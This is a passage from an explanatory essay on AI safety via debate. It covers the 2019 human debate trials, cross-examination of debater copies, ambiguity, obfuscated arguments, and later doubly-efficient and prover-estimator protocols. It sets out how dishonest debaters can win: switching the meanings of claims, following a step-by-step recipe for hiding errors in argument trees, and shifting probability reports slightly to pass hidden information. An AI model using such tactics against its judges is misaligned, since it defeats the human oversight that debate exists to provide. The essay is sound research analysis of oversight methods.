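When a debate ended before reaching the depth limit, the 2019 rules required judges to assume that they would more likely than not have accepted any conceded objection if the debaters had argued about it. Judges also had to assume that no other claim had an obvious objection that they would probably have accepted.

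Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this was wrong. Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning. Any objection with a better than 10% chance of success is then worth making, so many objections will be bad. The honest debater should challenge one of them only if that gives a better chance of winning than conceding it.

Suppose the honest debater would still win 85% of the time after conceding an objection, but would win a debate about the objection only 80% of the time. The debater should therefore concede. A judge who follows the instruction will then conclude that the objection is probably sound, even though the same judge would have rejected it 80% of the time if it had been debated.

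The meaning of a debater's silence also depends on how the debate is going. When a debater with a 10% chance of winning raises no objection, they presumably couldn't find one with even a 10% chance of success, which is a good sign for the argument. If they had a 50% chance, their silence would mean only that they had no objection with better than even odds. The judge doesn't know these odds. The debaters can't simply work them out either, because the odds depend on what the judge will infer from silence.

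Christiano gave abramdemski a more general answer. With no rounds left, the judge should make their best guess. With *N* + 1 rounds left and no challenges, the judge should assume that both debaters could have defended everything they said in a debate of *N* more rounds. He added that this assumption would be false early in training, and that even at the end of training a judge would know only that neither debater expected to win such a debate by a significant margin.

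Both answers can still survive *N* rounds, and Christiano said that what the judge should infer in that case was "basically the open research question". He hoped the inference would get stronger as *N* grew. In practice, the team told judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable, and the more helpful debater usually won. Christiano didn't think more precise instructions were what the experiments most needed at that point.

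abramdemski was also worried about debaters who know when the debate will end. On the last move they can say something indefensible, because nobody can reply. On the move before that, they can say anything that takes more than one move to refute, and so on back through the debate. abramdemski suggested ending debates at random, so that every statement faces the same amount of possible scrutiny. Christiano thought the judge could handle this. If a debater says "X because Y and Z" with no rounds left, the judge shouldn't accept it unless Y, Z and the step to X are all self-evident.

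### Assuming that one debater is honest

Judges also had to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Under this assumption, a debater caught in a lie should lose, and anything both debaters agree on must be true. Barnes and colleagues expected judges to find it much easier to detect a lie than to weigh the overall strength of two arguments.

The experimenters assigned the roles, so judges could safely assume that one debater was honest. In AI training, both debaters may lie. Barnes and colleagues argued that this doesn't change the best strategy. If a judge who assumes one debater is honest prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, a debater can't do better than to be honest, regardless of how the judge handles debates between two liars.

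This argument concerns equilibrium, the point at which neither debater can gain by changing strategy. It does little to explain how a system reaches that point. Suppose one AI debater makes three false claims and the other makes ten. A developer would like the first to win, so that training favours fewer lies. But a judge who thinks one debater is perfectly honest might catch the first in a lie and give the win to the second. Barnes and colleagues recognised that without a reliable reward for being less dishonest, a system might never learn to be honest enough to win.

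A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' account thought the reward might exist anyway, because a debater who lies more will usually get caught first. If the judge catches one debater lying in 10% of rounds and the other in 30%, then in the first round where the judge catches anyone, the second debater is nearly four times as likely as the first to be the only one caught. But this depends on judges punishing lies about unimportant points, and the commenter expected a debater in trouble to start arguing that the point was irrelevant.

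The feedback may also be too sparse at the start, when neither system can debate well. In the discussion that abramdemski started, Vanessa Kosoy suggested training the systems on human debates first.

The equilibrium argument has its own problem, since it requires honesty to beat every dishonest strategy. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a later essay on the same questions, points out that if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, a human judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. It instead proposes assuming only that such replies are harder to find during training, even if they always exist.

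### When the debater knows where the error is

By August 2020 the team was fairly confident in the revised rules. In the call for outside volunteers, Barnes wrote that the honest debater should win if they understood why their answer was good and had practised a bit. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that the team thought changing the rules had fixed the failure to focus on the right claim.

There are good reasons to think these rules work in debates where the honest debater can point to the error. The opponent can't change the subject, because the next round has to be about a challenged objection. A debater who repeats an irrelevant question loses points, and debaters can now attack a set of true claims for being misleading. But the team published no win rates for these rules, so the evidence is mostly the judgment of the people who designed them.

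A debater can understand why their own answer is right without knowing where the opponent's argument goes wrong. The dishonest debater decides how to split up their own argument, and can split an easy problem into subproblems that are too hard for either debater. The honest debater can then fail to find the flaw, even though both debaters know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes this problem and proposes a different set of rules for it.

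## Ambiguous claims and questioning an earlier copy of the debater

An honest debater who knows which claim is false can steer the debate to that claim and still lose, because the other debater can say the claim meant something else. Barnes and colleagues found this a particular problem after they introduced descent.

Each descent takes a claim out of the surrounding argument, which often makes the claim's meaning clear, and the debaters have only 250 characters to clarify it. Barnes told Filan that someone who sees a phrase in one context can easily interpret it to fit that context, without realising that this reading conflicts with how the debater used the phrase elsewhere.

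Judges can't simply rule against whoever is ambiguous. The honest debater has the same 250 characters and will write ambiguous things too.

### Two readings of the iceberg's displacement

Suppose the dishonest debater wants the judge to accept Y, and argues that X is true and that X implies Y. X has a weak reading, which is true but doesn't imply Y, and a strong reading, which implies Y but is false. The dishonest debater defends the weak reading when the honest debater disputes X, and switches to the strong one when the honest debater disputes the step from X to Y.

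Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. In an ordinary argument, the audience can at least hear both versions. A debate that descends into one dispute never shows the judge the other. (The travel agent who moved the passport fee from one heading to another was doing much the same thing.)

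In one physics debate, a debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower once its air gets out, which increases its displacement, so the tub must overflow. Here X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

The ice cube from the earlier puzzle shows how X can seem true. It contains 100 grams of ice and a 30-millilitre bubble, and it displaces 100 millilitres of water. Suppose the whole bubble is below the waterline, so the submerged part is 70 millilitres of ice and 30 of air. If the bubble then opens and fills with water, the cube sinks until 100 millilitres of ice are submerged.

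| What "the iceberg's displacement" could mean | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice below the waterline | 70 ml | 100 ml |
| Ice and enclosed air below the waterline | 100 ml | 100 ml |
| Air pushed aside by the part above the water | 39 ml | 9 ml |

If the phrase refers only to the ice, the displacement does increase. But the water spills over only if the total displacement of the ice and air increases, and that stays at 100.

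The displacement "due to" the ice could also mean the space it takes up under water or the amount of water its weight pushes aside, which here means 70 or 100 millilitres. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the downward force the iceberg actually exerts, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air partly supports it. Barnes and colleagues thought any of these differences could easily decide whether a statement about the displacement was correct.

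The honest debater can try to explain that the opponent used the phrase in one sense earlier and is defending it in another sense now. Barnes and colleagues give an example explanation of about 220 characters, nearly the whole allowance for a round's objections. A lay judge also has to compare two uses of a phrase across two rounds to follow it. They wrote that this might work sometimes but didn't seem to work reliably in practice, and they expected it to work less well for concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

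If a claim has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent meant. The problem becomes serious when a debate relies on so many unclear terms that nobody can define them all in a text short enough for the judge to read. The dishonest debater then always has at least two readings left to choose from.

### Asking a copy that doesn't know what happened next

Barnes first considered having debaters write down every claim they might need in advance, but nobody can prepare a list that covers every question an opponent might ask. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what came later.

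This became cross-examination, which the honest debater used earlier to find out what "between 5 and 10" meant. A statement now means whatever its author would have said it meant immediately after writing it. Under the 2019 rules, it works like this:

1. A debater picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the debater who wrote that text, as they were just after writing it, answers in at most 200 characters.
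3. The questioner can repeat the question a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, with a fresh copy each time.
4. The questioner can then show the judge one question and answer in place of an argument, and may pick whichever answer is most useful.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchange that a debater chooses to show.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. Barnes and colleagues consider three possible responses.

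The copies usually say that "displacement" means only the ice's displacement. The honest debater accepts that this displacement increases but disputes that the water spills over. The dishonest debater can't switch to the total displacement of the ice and air, because the honest debater can show the judge the copy's answer.

The copies usually say it means the ice and the air. The honest debater now disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, because the air escapes instead of sinking and the total doesn't change.

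If the copies refuse to answer or say that neither option is right, the honest debater rephrases the question to deal with any reasonable complaint. If the copies still won't answer, the honest debater shows the judge that they are being evasive.

The third response is the weakest. Barnes and colleagues only "hope" that rephrasing will work, and they thought a debater might still defeat the method by mixing evasion and inconsistency. They were optimistic mainly because a debater has to say something specific to make an argument. A debater who has refused to say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later, because the opponent can quote the refusal.

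In the other two cases, the dishonest debater struggles because the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack. The answer "only the ice" helps the dishonest debater if the honest debater disputes the increase in displacement, but hurts if the honest debater disputes the spill. The honest debater can question the copy first and then raise the objection that its answer most strengthens.

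Answering at random doesn't help a dishonest debater either. If the copies give each answer half the time, ten questions will produce both answers in more than 99% of cases, and the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. But repeated questioning can also catch honest debaters. If an honest debater words an answer badly 2% of the time, an opponent who asks ten times has about an 18% chance of getting at least one bad answer to quote.

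Language models are easy to copy. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out that a developer can question the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a debater erases the opponent's memory of the current debate and asks the opponent whether a proposition is true or false, and the answer counts in the main debate.

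### A computation too large to write down

The team also had a theoretical reason to like cross-examination. Ordinary debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, and Barnes and colleagues link to a proof that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. These solutions may be exponentially long, far too long for a judge to read. NEXP contains PSPACE and is probably much larger. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

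The extra power comes from being able to ask about things nobody could write out. Suppose a program runs for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, or about a trillion when *n* = 40, and the dishonest debater gives the wrong final state. A state is the entire contents of the computer's memory at one moment. The dishonest debater describes the states at the start, halfway through and at the end. If the descriptions were complete, the honest debater could dispute whichever half contains a mistake, and after 40 halvings the judge would have a single step to check.

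A memory of a million bits, written as ones and zeros, would fill 4,000 messages of 250 characters. The dishonest debater can therefore only describe each state loosely, and the description can be interpreted in many ways.

The honest debater can handle this in the first round. The true starting state leads to one halfway state and the false final state requires a different one, so the two differ in at least one bit. The honest debater can ask for that bit to learn which half to dispute. But after another round or two, the debate is about a stretch of the computation whose beginning, middle and end are all vague. A huge number of middle states may fit some reading of the beginning, and a huge number some reading of the end, even if none fits both. The honest debater then can't find out which half is wrong with a manageable number of questions.

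Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the opponent from the start of the debate for any bit of any state. The copy doesn't know which part of the computation is in dispute. If it answers consistently, its answers amount to a complete record of the computation, even though nobody has written it down. That record ends in a false state, so it must contain a wrong step, which the honest debater can find by repeatedly halving the computation.

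The last step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater gives the bits from the record, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If they change a bit, the honest debater shows the judge what the copy said. The copy doesn't have to be perfectly consistent. As long as it gives its usual answer more than half the time, the honest debater can keep asking until that answer appears.

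### Knowing what the opponent would say

Nobody can ask the copy about each of a trillion states, so the honest debater has to know what it would answer without asking. Barnes and colleagues justify this by assuming that the two debaters are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows.

A commenter on their account disagreed, arguing that if two copies of a person each had a puzzle to solve as fast as possible, each would concentrate on their own puzzle and learn little about the other one. Another participant replied that the debaters would share activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it works on an input, as well as the same trained network. They would therefore be more like one model consulted twice than two separate models, though the participant was fairly uncertain about this detail. Barnes made the same assumption when she described the method to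 Filan.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds transparency tools, which would let a debater question an earlier copy and also inspect its inner workings. If these tools worked well enough, they might help the debater predict the copy's answers.

Even a debater who can predict every answer may lack the computing power to find the wrong step. The 2023 work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids this problem for computations that the honest debater can carry out in full. One debater writes out every step, the other names a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call pointing out a single error "cross-examination", but it doesn't require a copy of anyone. Good results for the newer method therefore don't necessarily apply to the one Barnes and colleagues tried to use with people.

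Consistent answers also leave a debater some freedom. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a form of cross-examination in which one debater reports a probability at each step and the judge penalises only errors above a certain size. They show that the debater can shift each report slightly, stay within the margin and still win. The debater can use these shifts to pass the judge information about an unrelated question, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose comparing reports over several rounds to catch a persistent bias.

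### Two substitutes for copying people

The OpenAI team couldn't copy its human debaters, so it needed rules that would have a similar effect.

One substitute was backtracking in good faith. Suppose the honest debater expects "the iceberg" to include the air, builds an objection on that, and then hears the opponent say that the phrase means only the ice. The debate goes back to the round where the opponent used the phrase. The opponent confirms its meaning, and they replay the debate from there, where the honest debater can make different moves. If they reach the end without going back, each must have correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, so the effect is the same as if both had committed to their meanings at the start.

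A losing debater could go back repeatedly to keep the debate from finishing. Barnes and colleagues therefore relied on both sides to argue in good faith and tell each other in advance what they meant. Without this cooperation, a debate could take exponentially long.

The other substitute used teams of two. Call one team Alice and Anna and the other Bob and Ben. Anna and Ben leave the room while Alice and Bob debate. Alice and Bob can write as many notes as they like about what they mean, which both of them can read but the judge can't. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer to suit later events, she can challenge it:

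1. Ben reads the debate and the notes only up to the statement in question, and answers the same question as Bob.
2. Anna reads the whole debate and both answers, without knowing who wrote which.
3. Anna guesses which answer is Ben's. If she is right, her team wins the debate.

If Bob has been consistent and his notes are clear, the two answers should look alike, and Anna can only guess. If Bob has changed his meaning, his answer should suit the current dispute suspiciously well, and Anna should be right more than half the time.

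### Reasons to challenge an honest answer

Readers of the 2020 account soon found problems with the team version. Anna has a 50% chance of being right even if she knows nothing. A dishonest team with a 20% chance of convincing the judge can therefore raise its chance of winning to 50% by challenging any answer. This incentive remains even if a wrong guess loses the debate. One commenter considered the incentive a fatal flaw and wanted a rule under which a baseless challenge would almost never succeed.

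A challenge also leaks information to Anna, because she gets to read the whole debate. If Alice has given conflicting answers and needs Anna to support one of them, she can make a challenge just to show Anna which one. Bob and Ben get no such opportunity. Limiting each debate to one challenge might make this worse, since the dishonest team could use it early to keep the honest team from doing so.

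Another commenter suggested asking Bob and Ben a yes-or-no question and letting Alice win if they disagree. Anna would then have nothing to guess. But Alice could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest partners might well answer differently. Bob and Ben could also agree to say "yes" to everything. Randomly reversing the question for one of them would help, as long as they couldn't tell which version they had. Yes-or-no questions would also catch fewer tricks than open ones, though with open questions someone has to decide whether "dog" and "canine" count as different answers.

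Ben could also try to predict how the debate will go and give the answer that Bob will need, and so could an AI copy. The honest debater can guard against this by waiting for the answer before deciding what to dispute.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were describing a simpler version in which the teammate reads the debate up to the original statement and then answers the cross-examination question directly. Nobody has to guess who wrote what, so a losing team can't use that guess to get an even chance of winning. This version also rewards debaters for writing clear notes. But a teammate who misunderstands honest notes may give an answer that looks like evidence of dishonesty.

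### A game that may never settle

Barnes and colleagues had a different worry about using cross-examination to train AI systems. A dishonest debater does best if all its copies give the same answer, so that the opponent can't show a contradiction, and if the opponent can't predict that answer. But the opponent is also a copy, so the debater has to give answers that its other copies can predict and the opponent can't.

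They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Both members of a team must play the same move or they lose, and they can't agree on a move in secret. If they choose at random, they match only a third of the time. If they settle on rock, the other team can work this out and play paper. The first team then does better to switch to scissors, the other team does better to switch to rock, and so on.

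Barnes and colleagues thought that the formal version of their game has no equilibrium, but that depends on the definition. Under the usual one, all four players choosing at random is an equilibrium, because no single player can do better by changing alone. Two teammates who both switch to rock will do better, though, and training would tend to change them together because they are the same model.

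If training cycles instead of converging, the team's argument that honesty is the best strategy is a poor guide to how the debaters will behave. Barnes and colleagues expected strange or unstable behaviour, and suspected that cross-examination might give dishonest debaters new ways to force a draw. These were predictions, since the team worked with people and had not trained any debaters this way.

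### What the human trials support

There is fairly good evidence that ambiguity is a real problem. The problem came up repeatedly in debates among people who understood the physics, and the iceberg example shows how it works.

There is much less evidence for the solution. Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples, but they did not report how many debates used it or compare results with and without it. Their three responses to the iceberg question illustrate what an honest debater could do, but don't show how often real dishonest debaters gave each response or how judges evaluated it. They had not tested the team version when they published their account. The December 2020 update lists backtracking and the simpler team version as solutions but gives no results for either.

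Backtracking also leaves out the hardest part of the test, which is whether cross-examination would force a hostile opponent to commit to a meaning. Under these rules, the dishonest debater agrees to say what a phrase means and to stick to it, so a trial can only show that an honest debater is able to expose the flaw after that commitment. Barnes and colleagues accepted this because they believed the incentives would work for AI systems and only needed a practical version for people. But whether the incentives work is one of the main things an experiment would need to test.

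Barnes also listed ambiguity among the problems that the team thought its new rules had fixed. She was well placed to judge because she had watched and taken part in many of the debates, and clearer commitments plausibly improved them. Still, the trials are better evidence for making debaters commit to a meaning than for using copies to enforce it. Developers can now test the use of copies directly with language models. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still considered it an open question which debate methods from their theoretical work would carry over to practice.

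## Arguments whose error neither debater can find

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes and how far each would squirt water. The honest side had a good reason to think that, without friction, both would squirt equally far. If they didn't, somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of moving water to its speed:

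- Where water flows faster, its pressure is lower (if it loses no energy and stays at the same height).
- The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
- Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
- So one pipe squirts farther than the other.

Barnes found each step plausible but was still pretty sure the conclusion was wrong. The weak step is probably the one about squirting, because it ignores the speed the water already has inside the pipe. Slower water has more pressure but less speed, and the two can balance exactly. But the honest side couldn't name that step during the debate, and under the 2019 rules an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

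A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument anyway, because it is short and compelling. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on that. The judge would then be weighing one whole argument against another, which descending the argument tree was supposed to make unnecessary.

At the time, the team worried mostly that a dishonest debater could use long, confusing arguments to force a draw. A year later, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments deliberately, and said they had no fix. Irving and others had warned years earlier that the best play in a debate might take more computing power than the debaters have. The new observation was that people arguing in ordinary language could frequently put an honest opponent in this position.

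### A recipe for hiding the error

Barnes and Christiano describe roughly how to do it:

1. Start with the answer to defend, which may be false.
2. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Check that the subclaim would really help to support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
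5. Do the same again for each of these two claims.

When the answer is false, step 4 always contains an error. If the subclaim were obviously false, the honest debater would attack it, and if it were obviously true, they would attack the step from the subclaim to the answer. The 50% matters because it means the subclaim could easily be true or false, so the honest debater doesn't know which to attack.

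A version in formal logic shows that this can work perfectly. Let F be the false answer, and let A be a statement that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater claims that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is wrong. If A is false, it is the first claim, and if A is true, it is the second.

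The dishonest debater now supports each claim with another unsettled statement, B for the claim that A is true and C for the claim that A implies F. This gives four leaves:

- If B is true, then A is true.
- At least one of A and B is true.
- If C is true, then A implies F.
- C is true, or A implies F, or both.

Barnes and Christiano write two of these leaves in a more complicated but equivalent form. The first pair of leaves implies A, because A follows whether A or B is true. In the same way, the other pair implies that A implies F. Together, the four leaves prove F, so at least one must be false. The table below shows which leaf is false for each combination of truth values of A, B and C.

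| A | B | C | If B, then A | A or B | If C, then A implies F | C, or A implies F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| false | true | either | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | false | either | true | **false** | true | true |

Every row has exactly one false leaf. If A, B and C are like three independent coin flips, each row has a 25% chance of being the real one. The honest debater can work through this table, be certain that one leaf is false, and still have only a one in four chance of picking it.

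The dishonest debater can keep splitting any leaf P into "if D, then P" and "D or P", where D is another unsettled statement. If P is true, both new leaves are true, and if P is false, exactly one of them is false. The number of leaves doubles at each level, but there is still only one false leaf to find.

### The odds of finding it

If a tree has two branches at every fork and *d* levels of forks, an honest debater who guesses at each fork reaches the single false leaf with probability 2<sup>−*d*</sup>, or about one in a thousand for ten levels and one in a million for twenty.

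Debaters can miss every error even when an argument contains many. If *k* of the leaves are false, a random descent finds one with probability *k*/2<sup>*d*</sup>. At each fork, the debaters leave behind the errors on the branch they don't choose, which on average are half of those remaining. After log<sub>2</sub> *k* forks, only about one error remains in the part of the tree they can still reach, and after a few more there is probably none.

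| Levels | Leaves | False leaves | Chance that one random descent finds an error | Debates needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 47 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.1% | about 3,100 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% | about 190 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 0.0001% | about 3.1 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 16 | 0.0015% | about 200,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 25% | 11 |

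The argument in the last row goes wrong only when a quarter of its leaves are false. It is easy to check even though it has a million leaves, and most later attempts to solve the problem rely on arguments like it.

Barnes and colleagues had already worked out how errors shrink as a counting problem is divided into parts. The problem resembles the dispute about the primes up to 20, except that the debaters can no longer count everything. Suppose they can count exactly in ranges of up to 1,000 numbers and have to estimate in larger ones, but happen to know the correct total for one range of about a million. The dishonest debater claims a total eight too high. This debater estimates the count for each half, then adds the same small amount to both estimates so that they add up to the false total.

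On average, the dishonest debater's count for each half is four too high. The honest debater's estimates aren't accurate enough to detect this, so they pick a half at random, and the dishonest debater splits the excess again. Ten halvings reduce the range to about 1,000 numbers, few enough for both debaters to count. By then the average excess is 8/1,024, or less than 0.01. If the estimates were fairly good, the dishonest debater's count for this small range is very likely correct.

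These odds assume that the honest debater has no idea which branch contains the error. A debater who picks the right branch 90% of the time reaches a single error ten levels down in 35% of debates, compared with 0.1% for one who guesses. The recipe therefore depends on finding subclaims that the honest debater knows almost nothing about, even though they know the answer is false.

### Trees for the physics puzzles

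As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published trees for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the questions below it are meant to add up to the dishonest answer above. At all the early forks, it was unclear which half held the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except to check every node. This was their own assessment, since they hadn't systematically given the trees to other experts.

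They also wrote out honest argument trees for comparison, and these looked uncomfortably similar to the dishonest ones. With less than half of it expanded, the tree already had around 30 nodes. The debaters' largest disagreement at the leaves was between roughly 100% and 96%, which is why judges often needed to be 99% confident.

A four-point difference in the certainty of each leaf can decide an argument that needs every leaf. If a conclusion rests on 30 independent leaves and each is 99.9% certain, all of them hold 97% of the time. If each is 96% certain, that falls to 29%. A dishonest debater can therefore admit that each leaf is very probably right and still maintain that the conclusion is probably wrong.

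The honest tree for the puzzle about three icebergs had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a leaf. Barnes and Christiano thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one particular node. The debater would have to reorganise that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and buoyancy from both water and air. The tree is so large because wherever an expert would trust a shortcut, the honest debater has to give the lay judge an argument instead.

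### Why a judge can't just reject such arguments

A judge could rule against any long argument whenever the opposing debater says it probably contains a mistake somewhere. This would stop dishonest debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments, but it would also let them defeat an honest debater's long argument by making the same complaint.

A set of rules should be what computer scientists call sound, meaning that false answers lose, and complete, meaning that true answers can win. Rejecting every long argument helps with soundness but ruins completeness.

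Barnes and Christiano illustrate the conflict with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but finding the two primes is far harder. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, cites a test that shows this, and gives a proof that the test works. One part of the proof says that a lemma is true, and the other says that the lemma implies the test is always right.

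The dishonest debater says that there are no such factors. They pick a number X so that a factor seems equally likely to be below or above it, then claim that there is no factor below X and no factor above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one, for successive values of X, could use the answers to narrow the search and factor the number.

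The honest debater can only say that one of the two parts of the dishonest argument is wrong, but not which, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the two parts of the honest proof. As the debate moves to smaller claims, the judge sees one side say that a claim is correct and the other say that it is very likely correct but might not be. Every claim the judge checks in the honest argument is true, but so is almost every claim in the dishonest one, except in the rare debate that happens to land on a factor.

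Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate, because the two arguments look different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that experts can easily spot a bad step in a proof about primality tests, while nobody can easily spot a factor of a 617-digit number. Failing to find a mistake would then be evidence for the honest proof but not for the dishonest argument. Judges could learn to reject arguments whose errors can only be found by searching through a huge number of possibilities.

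In physics they saw no such obvious difference. They considered whether an obfuscated argument might be recognizable because it isn't what convinced the debater of the answer. But an honest debater often has to give the judge a different argument from the one that convinced them, since their own reasoning relied on instinct and simplifications. The honest trees show that length doesn't distinguish the two kinds of argument either.

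A reader of their update suggested holding a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected debaters to find it hard to defend their reasons for calling an argument obfuscated. A physicist may distrust an argument because, after solving many problems, they feel the approach is messy. They can be right and still have no evidence to show a lay judge.

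### How far limited debaters can reach

An argument tree with two branches at each fork has about a billion leaves after thirty rounds, but the all-powerful honest debater in the 2018 theorem would still know which leaf was false.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class of problems called MA. The name refers to Merlin, who provides a proof of at most polynomial length, and Arthur, who checks it in polynomial time using random numbers. In effect, somebody has to be able to write out the complete argument, so debate can handle a tree with a billion leaves only if the debaters have enough computation to go through all of them.

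If they have the resources for that, they may not need a descent at all. Both debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate human judgement could look for flaws. Barnes and Christiano thought debate might still help people check arguments too large for an unaided person to understand. But those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the AI system.

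The limit matters because an expert's knowledge can be much more compact than an argument a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can often justifiably be 90% confident in an answer, but can much less often write an argument for it, in a reasonable time, that a layperson could verify step by step. An AI system that had learned its own concepts from data would have the same problem, probably to a greater degree.

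The bottleneck here is the debaters' ability to find the error, not the judge's time. Under the logarithmic limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2026, a judge with all-powerful debaters can check a computation with about a million logic gates by reading 23 bits. Twenty of them name a faulty gate, and the other three give the values of that gate and its two inputs. The scheme fails if the debater who has to name the gate can't find the mistake.

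### Writing the whole argument out

One response is to accept the limit and work within it. In the doubly-efficient debates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed in 2023, the full argument is written out, so the honest debater never has to guess which branch to follow. If the argument takes *T* steps, the honest debater does roughly *T* log *T* work, only slightly more than *T*, and the judge checks a fixed number of steps, however large *T* is.

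They also cover cases where people disagree. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob can review all her decisions and dispute only this one. The organisers then ask raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

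Fragile arguments are still a problem here. If the final answer depends on thousands of predictions like Alice's, small errors can add up to a wrong conclusion even if no single error is large enough to catch. The proof therefore uses a number *K*, which measures how strongly small changes in human judgements can affect the answer, and the judge's work grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>. This work stays the same for longer arguments only if *K* also stays the same. With *K* equal to 1, the published rules require about 20 million human judgements on the disputed step, although a more efficient proof could presumably reduce this a lot.

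This answers obfuscation for arguments that a debater can write out in full, and when human judgements are consistent, it does so however the steps depend on each other. But it gives up the reason for descending through a tree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares it to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of a large program works, so thoroughly that the documents already answer any criticism a reviewer could make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments among their open problems, asking whether honest debaters could have an efficient strategy when the full argument is too long to write.

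### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, keeps the descent but no longer asks the opponent to find the error. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a short description of the rules:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
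4. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a person judges whether it is true.

Alice gains points if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named and loses points if it is wrong in the other direction. Each round also includes a check on whether Bob's estimates for the subclaims fit his earlier estimate for the claim above them. Later rounds count for more, so that an honest Alice who finally catches Bob can recover all the points she lost earlier.

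Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, the subclaim is true nine times out of ten, and she gains 0.1 each time. The tenth time she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero.

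Under the older rules, Bob's ignorance would have cost him the debate. Here he only has to be honest about it, and it is Alice who loses if neither of them can locate the flaw. (The rival travel agent who knew that the trip to Bali cost too much, but not which item was wrong, would do well as Bob.)

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that this works on average over the questions. For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob whose estimates she can't distinguish from the truth, and he needs only moderately more computing power than she does. The protocol is therefore sound even if Alice deliberately splits an easy question into impossible ones.

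The proof has some practical gaps. Bob's work grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims, a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each claim can have only a few subclaims. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure nobody could run, because each step requires knowing the true answers. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

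Bob must also have access to roughly the same knowledge as Alice. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving answered that the two should be the same model or similar ones. If Alice were much stronger, he expected she could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against.

### The price is paid by honest provers

Suppose Alice is honest and presents a correct proof that depends on all 100 of its lemmas. Bob, who is dishonest, says that exactly one lemma is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each lemma a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. Alice knows that every lemma is true, but whichever one she picks, Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion.

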